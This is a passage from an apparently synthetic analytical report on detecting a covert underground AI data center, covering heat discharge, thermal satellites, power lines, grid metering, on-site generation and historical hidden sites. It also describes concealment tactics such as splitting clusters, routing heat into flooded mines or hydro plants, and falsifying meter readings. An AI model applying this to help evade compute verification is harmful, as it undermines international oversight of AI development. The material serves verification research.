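The formula leaves out two effects that roughly cancel. Rock absorbs heat more slowly as it warms, so a site with a constant load would need about a quarter more wall area. An isolated tunnel 10 m wide would need about a third less, because heat spreads outward from it. Tunnels close together would lose that advantage because they would warm the same rock.

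Drilling boreholes would expose more rock to the heat, but it would be expensive. Absorbing 150 MW for a year would take about 6,400 holes, each 300 m deep and kept 20°C warmer than the rock. The rock would then be warmer at the start of the second year. Bahnhof's advisers warned of the same warming in the hill above Pionen, a data center with less than a hundredth of the power.

Slow conduction helps the concealer in one way. Warmth from a hall 30 m down takes several years to reach the surface, and from 300 m it takes centuries. A thermal camera overhead therefore can't detect a deep data center through the rock, only at the place where water or air comes out.

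### Flooded workings

Water in a flooded mine stores heat much more conveniently, because pumps can bring it to the computers. Warming 10 million cubic meters by 10°C takes about 4.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> joules, which a 150 MW site produces in 32 days. At Lefdal's present load of about 40 MW, the same warming would take four months.

A mine pool can absorb heat for longer if fresh groundwater flows through it. The mine-pool study in the previous section gave a capacity of up to 30.6 MW for one pool. A steady inflow of about 0.7 cubic meters a second could carry away that much heat while warming by 10°C, but the warm water would leave the mine at the same rate, and an inspector could measure it.

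Smaller sites are much easier to hide. The table compares the 150 MW site with Parshall's 32 MW cluster and with one of the 6 MW clusters that Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide.

| Requirement | 6 MW | 32 MW | 150 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water warming by 10°C | 0.14 m³/s | 0.77 m³/s | 3.6 m³/s |
| Air warming by 15°C | 330 m³/s | 1,800 m³/s | 8,300 m³/s |
| Outlet area at 10 m/s | 33 m² | 180 m² | 830 m² |
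| Wall area for one year, 20°C warmer | 0.6 km² | 3 km² | 14 km² |
| Time to warm 10 million m³ of water by 10°C | 2.2 years | 5 months | 32 days |

A 6 MW cluster beside a very large flooded mine could run for two years without releasing its heat outside. The mine water would have to mix well and have the volume of 200 example halls, so few mines would qualify. Four such sites would together match the 20,000 chips in Parshall's cluster. Splitting the computers among several mines could hide their heat far better than digging one site deeper.

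### Rivers, lakes and the sea

A 150 MW data center in a mine has to release its heat outside. If all of it went into a river flowing at 100 cubic meters a second, the water would warm by about 0.36°C after mixing. That is too little to stand out in most satellite images, but thermometers upstream and downstream could measure it easily. An inspector who also knew the river's flow could calculate how much heat the site was releasing.

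For the sea, Teague and colleagues estimate how fast a current must flow to keep 200 MW from warming the surface by more than 0.3°C. They assume that the heat mixes evenly through a stream of water 100 m wide and 10 m deep:

200 MW / (4.0 MJ × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17 m/s

Coastal currents are usually faster than this. The 0.3°C figure was chosen because sea surface temperature naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5°C even in steadier ocean basins. On the same assumptions, 150 MW would need a current of about 0.13 m/s.

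These figures apply to a cluster of underwater pods, which releases its heat over several hectares of seabed. A mine would more likely discharge through one pipe, and its water would be 10°C warmer than the sea at the outlet. The discharge would have to mix with about 120 cubic meters of seawater a second to cool to 0.3°C above the sea temperature. Before it mixed that much, the plume would be smaller but much warmer than the one in the estimate.

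Waste heat is easier to detect in calm water. Teague and colleagues calculate that 150 MW of heat released into a lake where the water drifts at 5 mm/s would warm the water by 0.68°C if the heat mixed through a depth of 35 m. In summer, when a warm surface layer can confine the heat to the top 10 m, the rise would be about 2.4°C.

A closed lake eventually has to lose the extra heat through its surface, wherever the pipe discharges it. Each square meter loses very roughly 35 W more for every degree of warming, depending on the wind, so shedding 150 MW would require warming about 4.3 square kilometers of surface by 1°C. In winter, the same heat could melt up to 14 hectares of ice 30 cm thick each day, and ordinary satellite images would show the open water.

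A deep fjord is better for hiding a data center's waste heat. Where rivers make the surface water less salty, water drawn from depth can still be denser than the surface water after the data center warms it, so the plume may spread out below the surface. This could happen at a site like Lefdal.

An existing power station could mask the plume completely. A nuclear plant that generates 1,000 MW of electricity discharges about 2,000 MW of heat, so another 150 MW would enlarge its plume by only 7 or 8 percent. An inspector could compare the plant's heat with its electrical output, but would need accurate measurements of both.

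### What thermal satellites can resolve

Teague and colleagues cite a 2006 study that used satellites to track warm water from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant for up to 100 km. They compare the plant's 5,900 MW with a data center's 150 to 200 MW, but 5,900 MW is the plant's electrical output. The plant would have discharged about 12,000 MW of heat at the surface, 80 times as much as a 150 MW data center.

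Thermal images from Landsat 8, an American survey satellite, have a resolution of 100 m. The warm patch of lake in the example above would cover about 430 pixels, and a plume 100 m wide in a coastal current would be one pixel across. An 830 square meter air outlet would fill a twelfth of a pixel, so even an outlet 15°C warmer than its surroundings would raise the pixel's average temperature by only about 1.2°C. Sunny and shaded slopes can differ in temperature by more than that.

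Newer commercial satellites capture much more detail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that the imaging company SatVu launched HotSat-2, which has a resolution of up to 3.5 m, on March 30, 2026. At that resolution, the air outlet would cover nearly 70 pixels. HotSat-2 had begun commercial work by late June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) announced pictures from a third satellite in December.

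HotSat-2 is less suited to measuring the sea. It works at wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometers, but measuring water temperature accurately requires two channels, near 11 and 12 micrometers, to correct for moisture in the air. Europe's Sentinel-3 satellites have these channels but a much coarser resolution. ESA's *First thermal images from Sentinel-3C radiometer* presents the first land and sea temperatures from the newest of them.

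This limitation matters less close to an outlet. An analyst looking for a plume needs the contrast with nearby water in the same image more than the exact temperature, so HotSat-2 might still show discharge that is several degrees warmer. HotSat-2 is also well suited to detecting engine exhaust, because a metal stack at 430°C radiates most strongly near 4.1 micrometers, whereas radiation from water at 15°C peaks near 10.

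Because a data center stays in one place, an analyst could average many images to detect warming below the 0.3°C threshold. Averaging 100 clear images would reduce natural variations tenfold if those variations were independent from image to image. Currents and shallow water also create permanent warm patches, so the analyst would need images from before the site started up for comparison.

### Cooling towers and vents

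Without a river or sea nearby, the site has to release its heat into the air. Cooling towers need less airflow than dry cooling because they evaporate water. If evaporation removed all 150 MW of heat, it would use about 5,300 cubic meters of water a day.

Analysts already estimate a data center's power from such equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a model based on the number and size of cooling units and their fans. For seven towers at a Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 m across, the model gave 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Five such towers could cool the 150 MW site.

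The estimate depends on identifying the cooling equipment correctly. Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated an unrealistic 1.5 GW. Manufacturers' data suggest that true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, although the model's estimates have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of the available reference values. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which can house tens of thousands of chips without obvious fans outside.

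A data center in a mine loses much of its advantage over one in an ordinary building if its cooling equipment has to be outside, because massive chillers are hard to hide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 43 percent of US commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. Five big towers on a hillside with no large building nearby would therefore look unusual, unless they belonged to a deep, hot mine that already had a cooling plant for its workers.

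Happer and colleagues overestimated the shimmer above a warm vent because they used a value for how strongly air bends light that is nearly four times too high. With the correct value and air only 15°C warmer than its surroundings, the background would still appear to move by about nine times the smallest shift their 6 cm lens could resolve. The plume from a 150 MW site would be much thicker than the 3 m they assumed, so it would probably be easy to see from 3 km away.

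### Power lines and substations

A supply of 150 MW at 132 kV needs about 660 A in each of three conductors. Overhead lines are visible from above. Burying them removes the pylons, but the trench leaves a temporary scar and the cables still produce a magnetic field.

Happer and colleagues heard about airborne sensors that could detect power lines from up to 40 km away and buried ones to a depth of 100 m. A long wire can be detected from farther away than the compact loop in the section on depth because the wire's field weakens only in proportion to distance. One ampere of unbalanced current in the wire, returning through the ground far away, would produce about 670 picotesla at 300 m, compared with 3.7 picotesla from one ampere in the loop. At 40 km, the current in the wire would still produce 5 picotesla, about 100 times the sensor's noise in a 1 Hz band.

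Except in very remote areas, other power lines would swamp such a weak field well short of 40 km. The 100 m depth is more plausible, because three cables 20 cm apart carrying 660 A would produce about 3,000 picotesla at 100 m even with perfectly balanced currents, although twisting them together would greatly reduce the field. An inspector who found such a cable could follow it to the mine.

One of the panel's more ambitious ideas was to measure current from 100 km away by using radar to detect vibrations in the cables and towers. The panel expected movements of 0.01 to 1 mm, but acknowledged that it would take considerable research to show the method could work.

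Current practice relies more on photographs and public records. The Federation of American Scientists describes three substations visible from orbit at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis. The local utility had labeled one as 8 MW and another as 150 MW on a satellite image. The third was about the same size as the 150 MW substation, so an analyst could infer a similar capacity, and the utility later confirmed plans for another 150 MW. Estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW.

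A state could put its transformers underground, as Lefdal does, but the cable would still have to connect to the public grid at a substation with enough spare capacity.

### What grid records can show

Electricity meters can reveal a hidden data center without anyone seeing the site. The power flowing into part of a grid must equal customers' use plus losses in the wires, so if there is a hidden load, metered use and losses add up to less than the power supplied. Parshall describes how BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, used about 9,000 monitoring devices to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the theft by over 80 percent. The growers had been taking about 850 GWh a year at some 4,000 sites, an average of 97 MW in total. One 150 MW data center would use more than all of them combined.

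Customers this large are also rare. Parshall estimates that around fifty American industrial sites, excluding data centers and cryptocurrency mines, average 150 MW or more. These are refineries, steel mills, smelters and other heavily documented plants. Inspectors could visit all of them, but a 16-chip cluster could be hidden at any of about 235,000 customers that use more power than it does.

Power records may reveal what the computers are doing. Parshall finds that the rhythm of the load differs between training and inference, the everyday running of finished models, and that the difference can be detected upstream of the data center's own meter. A drainage pump would not produce the same rhythm. Vibration and gravity measurements give less direct evidence of AI training.

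All this assumes that nobody has falsified the measurements. Parshall considers a private operator in a country where the inspector can trust the grid's meters. If the state is hiding the data center, it can order the utility to falsify the readings. Inspectors would then need their own meters at substations and power stations, and the agreement would have to give them access.

### Generating power on site

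A concealer can avoid the grid by generating power at the mine, but most generators add heat. An engine that turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity burns 375 MW of fuel to supply 150 MW. All 375 MW eventually becomes heat, 225 MW in the engines and exhaust and 150 MW in the computers and cooling equipment. The table compares power sources for the same 150 MW of computing and cooling.

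| Source | Fuel per day | Total heat | Main outward signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | None on site | 150 MW | Lines or cable, substation, grid records |
| Diesel engines | 900,000 liters | 375 MW | About 30 road tankers a day, hot exhaust |
| Gas engines or turbines | 900,000 m³ | 375 MW | Pipeline, hot exhaust |
| Nuclear reactor | About 10 kg of uranium fuel | 450 MW | Three times the cooling flow |
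| Underground hydroelectric plant | None | 150 MW | Intake, outlet and river |

Diesel is suitable for emergencies but not for a two-year training run, which would take about 22,000 tanker loads. A gas pipeline would eliminate the tankers, but the turbines would still produce exhaust. In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but the Federation of American Scientists reports that aerial photographs taken in 2025 showed 35. Putting turbines underground would hide the machines, but their exhaust would still be hot when it reached the surface.

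A reactor needs very little fuel and produces no smoke. Scher and Thiergart note that reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and think this could make substantial covert generation possible. Reactors can also be built under rock, as the Soviet Union showed in Siberia. But a reactor supplying 150 MW of electricity at an efficiency of one third would, together with the computers, release 450 MW of heat. Removing that heat with water that warms by 10°C would take nearly 11 cubic meters a second. The concealer would also have to hide an undeclared reactor, which could attract more attention than the data center.

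Hydropower is probably the hardest case for an inspector. Many hydroelectric plants already have turbines, tunnels and transformers inside a mountain, along with a large flow of cold water. With a drop of 300 m, generating 150 MW takes about 57 cubic meters of water a second, and a data center using all that power would warm the water by only 0.6°C. It would need no fuel and no new power line. An inspector could still calculate the plant's output from the flow and the drop, then compare it with the electricity that reached the grid.

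Parshall similarly notes that a factory that generates its own power must export less electricity, cut production or burn more fuel if it diverts electricity to hidden computers. The evidence is then in the plant's energy balance rather than on the electricity meter, and inspectors can check that balance only if they have the plant's records.

### Why these signals matter to the geophysical search

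Most evidence of a data center's power use, heat and airflow is not geophysical. Inspectors don't have to detect warm water, exhaust, fuel deliveries, cooling towers or grid records through the rock, so deeper burial and better vibration-isolating springs do not hide them. The magnetic field of a supply cable and the vibration of fans and pumps are geophysical signals, but they can also appear far from the underground halls, where the cover may be only a meter of soil.

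These signals can give inspectors the short list of places that a geophone search needs. If only 50 of the 10,000 known voids in the previous section's example have access to 150 MW of power and a way to release the heat, the chance that an alarm is real rises from about 1 percent to

1 / (1 + 0.01 × 49) ≈ 67 percent

With so few candidate sites, inspectors could also leave geophones at each one for months, which would recover some of the sensitivity lost to depth and vibration-isolating springs. Even if the machines were still too quiet to detect, an unexplained 150 MW of electricity in a power line or heat in a river would justify a visit.

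Geophysical countermeasures are therefore most useful at sites where the power draw and waste heat are already hidden. For example, a 6 MW cluster in a working mine could release its heat into a flooded level, and its load might be small enough to pass for that of pumps and ventilation. Inspectors might then have little except vibration to look for, and mounting the equipment on good springs could determine whether they find the cluster.

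## How hidden underground sites have been found or missed

Governments and criminals have hidden invasion tunnels, reactors, uranium plants and drug farms underground. In the best-documented cases, outsiders usually learned of the site from a person, a satellite image of construction work or a mistake by the builders. Geophysical instruments mostly helped searchers pinpoint sites they already suspected. These cases offer evidence on depth, masking and the reuse of old spaces, but none of the sites was an AI data center and none is known to have relied on vibration isolation.

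### The tunnels under the Korean border

North Korea dug tunnels under the demilitarized zone (DMZ) so that its troops could invade the South by surprise. South Korean and American teams found four of them between 1974 and 1990, in a search that involved hundreds of people.

From late 1973, strange noises and explosions came from parts of the Korean Demilitarized Zone, and seismic monitoring confirmed that someone was digging with explosives, according to The Korea Times. Searchers did not know where to look until a North Korean engineer defected and gave approximate locations for two tunnels.

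In November 1974, a South Korean patrol found the first tunnel after seeing steam rise from the ground and hearing underground explosions, according to the U.S. Army. Korean War Educator, a website about the war, gives its depth as only 0.45 m, which may be the depth at its shallowest point.

Acting on intelligence reports, South Korea then had a mineral company drill 69 boreholes near Cholwon, in the center of the DMZ, but the company found nothing. American army engineers, who normally drilled water wells for military bases, took over in March 1975. After 12 days of drilling around the clock, they hit a void 155 feet (47 m) down.

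The 69 empty holes are not surprising, because the second tunnel is about 2 m wide and the DMZ is about 250 km long. It would take a line of about 125,000 boreholes to be sure of hitting every tunnel of that width. If a defector narrowed the location to 1 km, about 500 would be enough.

The defector Kim Bu-seong reported a third tunnel near Panmunjom, but the drilling team struggled to match his description because the landscape looked different from the south. On June 10, 1978, a dynamite charge exploded in an old, abandoned borehole. The U.S. Army account suggests the charge was faulty and had been there for years. The team concentrated on that area and reached the tunnel in October. The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, gives its depth as 73 m.

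Geophysics seems to have contributed most to finding the fourth tunnel, which runs through granite and related rock in the eastern mountains. *North Korean Infiltration Tunnels and Clandestine Tunnel #4*, by Lavin and Rogers, describes a search with seismographs at depths of 100 to 500 feet (30 to 150 m), along with boreholes. The searchers found the tunnel on December 24, 1989, at a depth of 145 m. It was 2.5 to 3 km long, measured from its suspected starting point. The diggers had advanced about 4 m a day, so they had probably been digging for about two years.

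Happer and colleagues attributed the four discoveries mainly to defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck. They concluded that underground structures are very hard to find, especially below 30 m, even with aerial photographs, access to the ground above and many years to search. A 1990 South Korean defense white paper, quoted in The National Interest's *North Korea's Most Lethal Weapon Isn't Nuclear Weapons (It's Underground Tunnels)*, also described tunnels 2 m wide and hundreds of meters deep as very hard to find.

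### What the tunnels imply for a data center

The 30 m figure comes largely from experience with narrow tunnels, so it probably exaggerates how hard it would be to confirm a suspected data center. Directly above the fourth tunnel, gravity would be weaker by about 1 µGal, a tenth of the smallest change a good gravimeter can detect. The 500 m example data hall would weaken it by about 21 µGal at the same depth. A finished tunnel is also silent unless someone is using it, while a data center's pumps and transformers run all the time.

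Finding an unknown data center could still be harder than finding the Korean tunnels, because it could be under any suitable hill in the country. The Korean teams knew that every invasion tunnel had to cross the DMZ, so they could search along one strip of land.

Searchers may have missed most of North Korea's tunnels under the DMZ. Happer and colleagues cite defectors' reports that North Korea had completed about a dozen by the 1970s. The Korea Times describes an order for each of the 11 North Korean divisions along the DMZ to dig two tunnels, or 22 in total. The Seattle Times' *Thousands of North Korean tunnels hide arms secrets* (2003) reports that South Korean investigators had found four and thought there could be as many as 20 more. These estimates rely heavily on defectors, and some of the tunnels ordered may never have been dug.

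FOX 13 Seattle's *Is North Korea still digging tunnels to the South?* reports no tunnel discoveries after 1990. It also describes a retired South Korean general, Hahn Sung-Chu, who believed that North Koreans were tunneling under an apartment block in Seoul. He relied on residents' complaints about vibration and on dowsers, who claim to sense hidden objects. He said underground explosions had blocked his two boreholes before his team could lower a camera. A country that expects hidden tunnels will get many reports like this, and inspectors would need a quick way to rule them out.

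### Krasnoyarsk-26

The Soviet Union built a much larger underground site at Krasnoyarsk-26, a secret city in Siberia now called Zheleznogorsk. Its reactors, which made plutonium for nuclear weapons, were inside a mountain beside the Yenisei River, perhaps 200 m or more below the surface. The river supplied cooling water. Construction began in 1950, and plutonium production began in 1958.

Soviet planners worried about waste heat from the start. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* quotes a 1945 letter about the country's first plutonium plant, in the Urals. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, warned that steam from cooling towers would reveal the plant, especially in winter. He proposed moving it to a lake, which could cool the reactors without towers. When others objected that reconnaissance pilots could navigate by the lake, he replied that the area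 had many lakes of similar shape.

Workers could also reveal the sites. More than 27,000 prisoners were working at Krasnoyarsk-26 in 1953. Across the nuclear program, the security service avoided using prisoners who were close to release, and sent many to remote camps after construction ended. Soldiers who worked on the sites had to sign 25-year secrecy agreements. The cities did not appear on maps.

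Despite the secrecy around Krasnoyarsk-26, someone who had been there in mid-1957 told the CIA about it, according to *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018). The source, possibly a German prisoner of war who had since gone home, called the plant "entirely underground" and described tremendous heat rising from the elevator shaft. Some people there were convinced it was an atomic plant, although guards were forbidden to speculate about it. Plutonium production had not yet begun, so the heat probably did not come from reactors at full power.

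Satellite images later showed the site's surroundings. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970), a US intelligence report titled with the CIA's name for the site, identifies steam pipes leading to the tunnel entrances, a demolished labor camp and two 35 kV power lines to the underground area. At 400 A each, the two lines could carry nearly 50 MW. But the analysts could not determine what a nearby factory made, even though its buildings and rail cars were visible in the images.

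By 1965, according to Bukharin, US intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet center producing plutonium or enriched uranium, but it knew much less about what happened inside them. From images and information about the electricity grid, analysts had reasonable estimates of how much power the uranium plants used, but not of how efficiently they used it. In 1964, they thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to be enriching much uranium with centrifuges, but a full industrial centrifuge plant was already running. An inspector who knew a data center's power draw would face a similar problem, because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity.

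Some ordinary-looking sites may have escaped notice. Bukharin doubts that the CIA knew in the 1960s about factories and institutes in Moscow and three other cities that worked on the non-nuclear parts of warheads. This supports Teague and colleagues' view that a disguised building can be easier to hide than a mine, at least when the work inside needs no unusual power supply or cooling.

### Fordow

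Iran's Fordow plant used centrifuges to enrich uranium inside a mountain near Qom. Its main halls are an estimated 80 to 90 m underground (Cotovio and Lendon, *Built inside a mountain and hardened against bunker-busting bombs*). Iran disclosed the plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in September 2009. US officials believed it did so because it had learned that the plant was no longer secret.

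Iran kept the enrichment plant from the public for between two and seven years, depending on when the project is considered to have begun. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* cites the IAEA's finding that construction began between 2002 and 2004 and resumed in 2006. The Institute for Science and International Security (2009) found no construction in an image from June 2006 but clear activity a year later. It suggested that Iran might have reused an existing tunnel complex, so the covered entrances visible since 2004 may originally have had another purpose.

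US intelligence knew about the tunnels for much of that time. A senior official told Fox News that satellite images of digging were one of several useful sources. In The American Presidency Project's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), White House officials said they had information about the site's purpose from the beginning. They said they waited to reveal it because the facility could have had several uses at such an early stage.

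An Inter Press Service report republished by Common Dreams (2009) casts doubt on that account. It says the 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iran mentioned no evidence of a second enrichment site, even though the tunnels near Qom were under constant surveillance. The US government's talking points, in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, say that confidence in the site's purpose increased in 2009, when Iran was installing the infrastructure for centrifuges.

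On either account, seeing the tunnels was easier than proving what they were for. A data center's purpose could also go unproven for a while, since an empty hall with a road and a power cable might be a warehouse or a command post. But 20,000 AI chips need far more electricity than 3,000 centrifuges, so a data center's cables and cooling pipes should make its purpose clearer before the computers arrive.

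Even after the Fordow plant became public, outsiders relied on more than images. Cotovio and Lendon say that much of what is known about it comes from documents stolen by Israeli intelligence. The War Zone's *Iran’s Fordow Nuclear Site Likely Sealed Up Before B-2 Strikes* reports that satellites photographed 16 cargo trucks on the road to the site's entrance in June 2025, shortly before the United States bombed it. The cargo inside the trucks was not visible in the images.

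### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

Kumchang-ri in North Korea had nearly every outward sign of a secret nuclear site. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that satellite images from 1989 showed tunnels and pipelines under construction. The same military crew had built the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and the dams and pipes looked suitable for cooling a reactor. *Kumchangni*, from the Federation of American Scientists, cites an estimated volume of 400,000 cubic meters, equal to eight of the example data halls. A South Korean lawmaker predicted in 1998 that the site would soon produce enough plutonium for eight to ten bombs a year.

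North Korea first demanded $300 million for a visit and eventually received 600,000 tons of food worth about the same amount. At that price, seven inspections a year would cost about $2 billion, so an agreement would need to settle the terms of access in advance.

A team of 14 Americans inspected the North Korean site from May 20 to 22, 1999, and measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex. The State Department found that the tunnels were almost all bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment, according to findings reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). The department concluded that the site was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor but could house one after substantial changes. *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reports that the tunnels were still empty and unfinished on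 a return visit in May 2000.

A gravity or seismic survey would probably have made the false alarm worse by confirming a very large void. Three days of work with cameras and measuring equipment settled a question that ten years of satellite images had not. Human sources can also mislead. NTI mentions a defector's claim that the tunnels vented fumes from an underground uranium mill about 30 km away, which would have required an extraordinarily long duct.

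### Two criminal bunkers

In September 2019, German police raided a data center that hosted illegal markets and other criminal websites in a former NATO bunker at Traben-Trarbach. The bunker went five floors deep and had 5,000 square meters of space. DW's *Darknet cybercrime servers hosted in NATO bunker* reports that police seized 200 servers. At a typical 300 to 500 W each, these would have drawn 60 to 100 kW, less than a thousandth of the power of a 150 MW site.

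The raid followed a five-year investigation, according to the German broadcaster DW. Krebs on Security (2019) reports that at least two of the accused had already lost an earlier bunker business to a police raid. According to the cybersecurity podcast Malicious Life, a fire had drawn the authorities' attention to the operators' previous bunker, in the Netherlands. A web host also has to stay connected to its customers, and investigators can trace those connections. An AI training cluster needs no outside customers, and its operators can carry the finished model out on a disk.

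The cannabis farm at Chilmark, in southwest England, is a closer match for a hidden cluster because it needed constant power, cooling and secrecy. Its operators grew more than 4,000 plants in about 20 rooms of a 1980s government bunker. The Independent's *Three men jailed for turning nuclear bunker into £2m-a-year cannabis factory* says one of them leased the bunker in 2013 and first used it to store film memorabilia. Police raided the farm in February 2017 after a tip-off, according to HuffPost. It had therefore run for at most about four years.

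The blast doors of a nuclear bunker housing a cannabis factory were too strong to force, so police waited for three men to come out and used their keys. Swindon 24's *Three men plead guilty following cannabis factory in nuclear bunker* (2017) reports a police estimate that the stolen electricity was worth about £250,000. BBC News' *Secret nuclear bunker cannabis gang jailed* reports that the court heard a figure of £650,000 at the sentencing. If the theft lasted two years and electricity cost 12 pence per kWh, the average load was between 120 and 310 kW. The cannabis growers that BC Hydro traced in Canada averaged about 24 kW per site.

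A power company could have detected a theft of this size, but public accounts attribute the discovery to the tip-off. The gang took on several people who could have revealed the site. Four gardeners lived in the bunker, and Police Professional's *Underground drug farm owners jailed* reports that the operators hired professional electricians to make the illegal connection. The operators also drilled a borehole for water.

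Heat has exposed illicit computing above ground. In May 2021, police in England's West Midlands raided an industrial unit they believed was a cannabis farm, partly because a drone had detected unusual heat. They found about 100 machines mining bitcoin with stolen electricity. If the machines had been under rock, the drone could have detected their heat only at the vent.

### The cases compared

| Site | Depth | What it held | What first exposed it | Role of geophysics | Time hidden |
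|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Korean tunnel | 0.45 m, by one account | Invasion route | Steam and explosions | Confirmed digging in the area | About a year after the first noises |
| Second Korean tunnel | About 50–160 m | Invasion route | Defector and other intelligence | Drilling pinpointed it | Over a year after the first noises |
| Third Korean tunnel | 73 m | Invasion route | Defector, then a chance explosion | Drilling pinpointed it | Probably several years |
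| Fourth Korean tunnel | 145 m | Invasion route | Unclear | Seismographs and boreholes helped find it | Probably about 2 years or more |
| Krasnoyarsk-26 | Perhaps 200 m or more | Plutonium reactors | Human source by 1957 | None known | Up to 7 years |
| Fordow | 80–90 m | Enrichment plant | Satellite images and other intelligence | None known | 2–7 years from the public |
| Kumchang-ri | Unclear | Nothing | Satellite images of construction | None known | Suspected for 10 years |
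| Traben-Trarbach | Five floors | Criminal data center | Police investigation | None known | At least 5 years under investigation |
| Chilmark | Unclear | Cannabis farm | Tip-off | None known | At most about 4 years |

### The sites nobody found

Apart from Kumchang-ri, every site in the table is a secret that failed. Successful secrets are missing, so the table can show how concealment fails but not how often. This is selection bias, and the Korean tunnels give a rough idea of how much it matters. If N tunnels existed in 1974 and searchers found four in 16 years, the chance h of finding any particular tunnel in a given year follows from

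(1 − h)<sup>16</sup> = 1 − 4/N

If there were a dozen tunnels, h, the yearly chance of discovery, is about 2.5 percent. If there were 22, it is about 1.3 percent. At those rates, a project that spent two years on construction and two years on training a model would have only a 5 to 10 percent chance of being discovered. Someone who counted only the four known tunnels would conclude that searchers had found them all.

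These percentages don't predict how often data centers would be found, because data centers are larger and louder than tunnels but could be anywhere. They also depend on defectors' estimates of N and on the assumption that all the tunnels existed from the start.

The Soviet nuclear program is a better test for large sites, because historians can now list its main facilities whether or not Western intelligence found them. The centers that made plutonium or enriched uranium were founded between 1946 and 1956, and the United States had identified all of them by 1965, so none stayed hidden for more than 19 years. But most were above ground, and a training run takes far less than 19 years.

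Secrecy also distorts the public evidence about sensors. Intelligence agencies have good reason to hide methods that work, and White House officials who discussed Fordow refused repeatedly to say how they had learned about it. Geophysics may therefore have contributed more to finding hidden sites than the public record suggests.

### Years of secrecy and leaks during construction

The evidence suggests that a site can stay hidden underground for years. A tunnel 145 m down went unnoticed until it was kilometers long, and growers at Chilmark harvested several crops in a government-built bunker. A state that needed only two years of computing could finish before inspectors found the site.

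The evidence also suggests that people and supplies reveal large sites. Foreign intelligence learned of both Krasnoyarsk-26 and Fordow before they began production. Both projects needed years of conspicuous construction, and the Soviet Union could not silence everyone even with closed cities and prison labor.

The risk of discovery therefore depends heavily on how much the concealer has to build. Outsiders discovered the big state projects during construction, and reusing a mine or building a smaller site would shorten that stage. By Andersson's ratios, a 6 MW cluster would take 240 to 300 person-years to build and about ten people to run. Someone still tipped off the police about Chilmark, which had a similarly small permanent staff.
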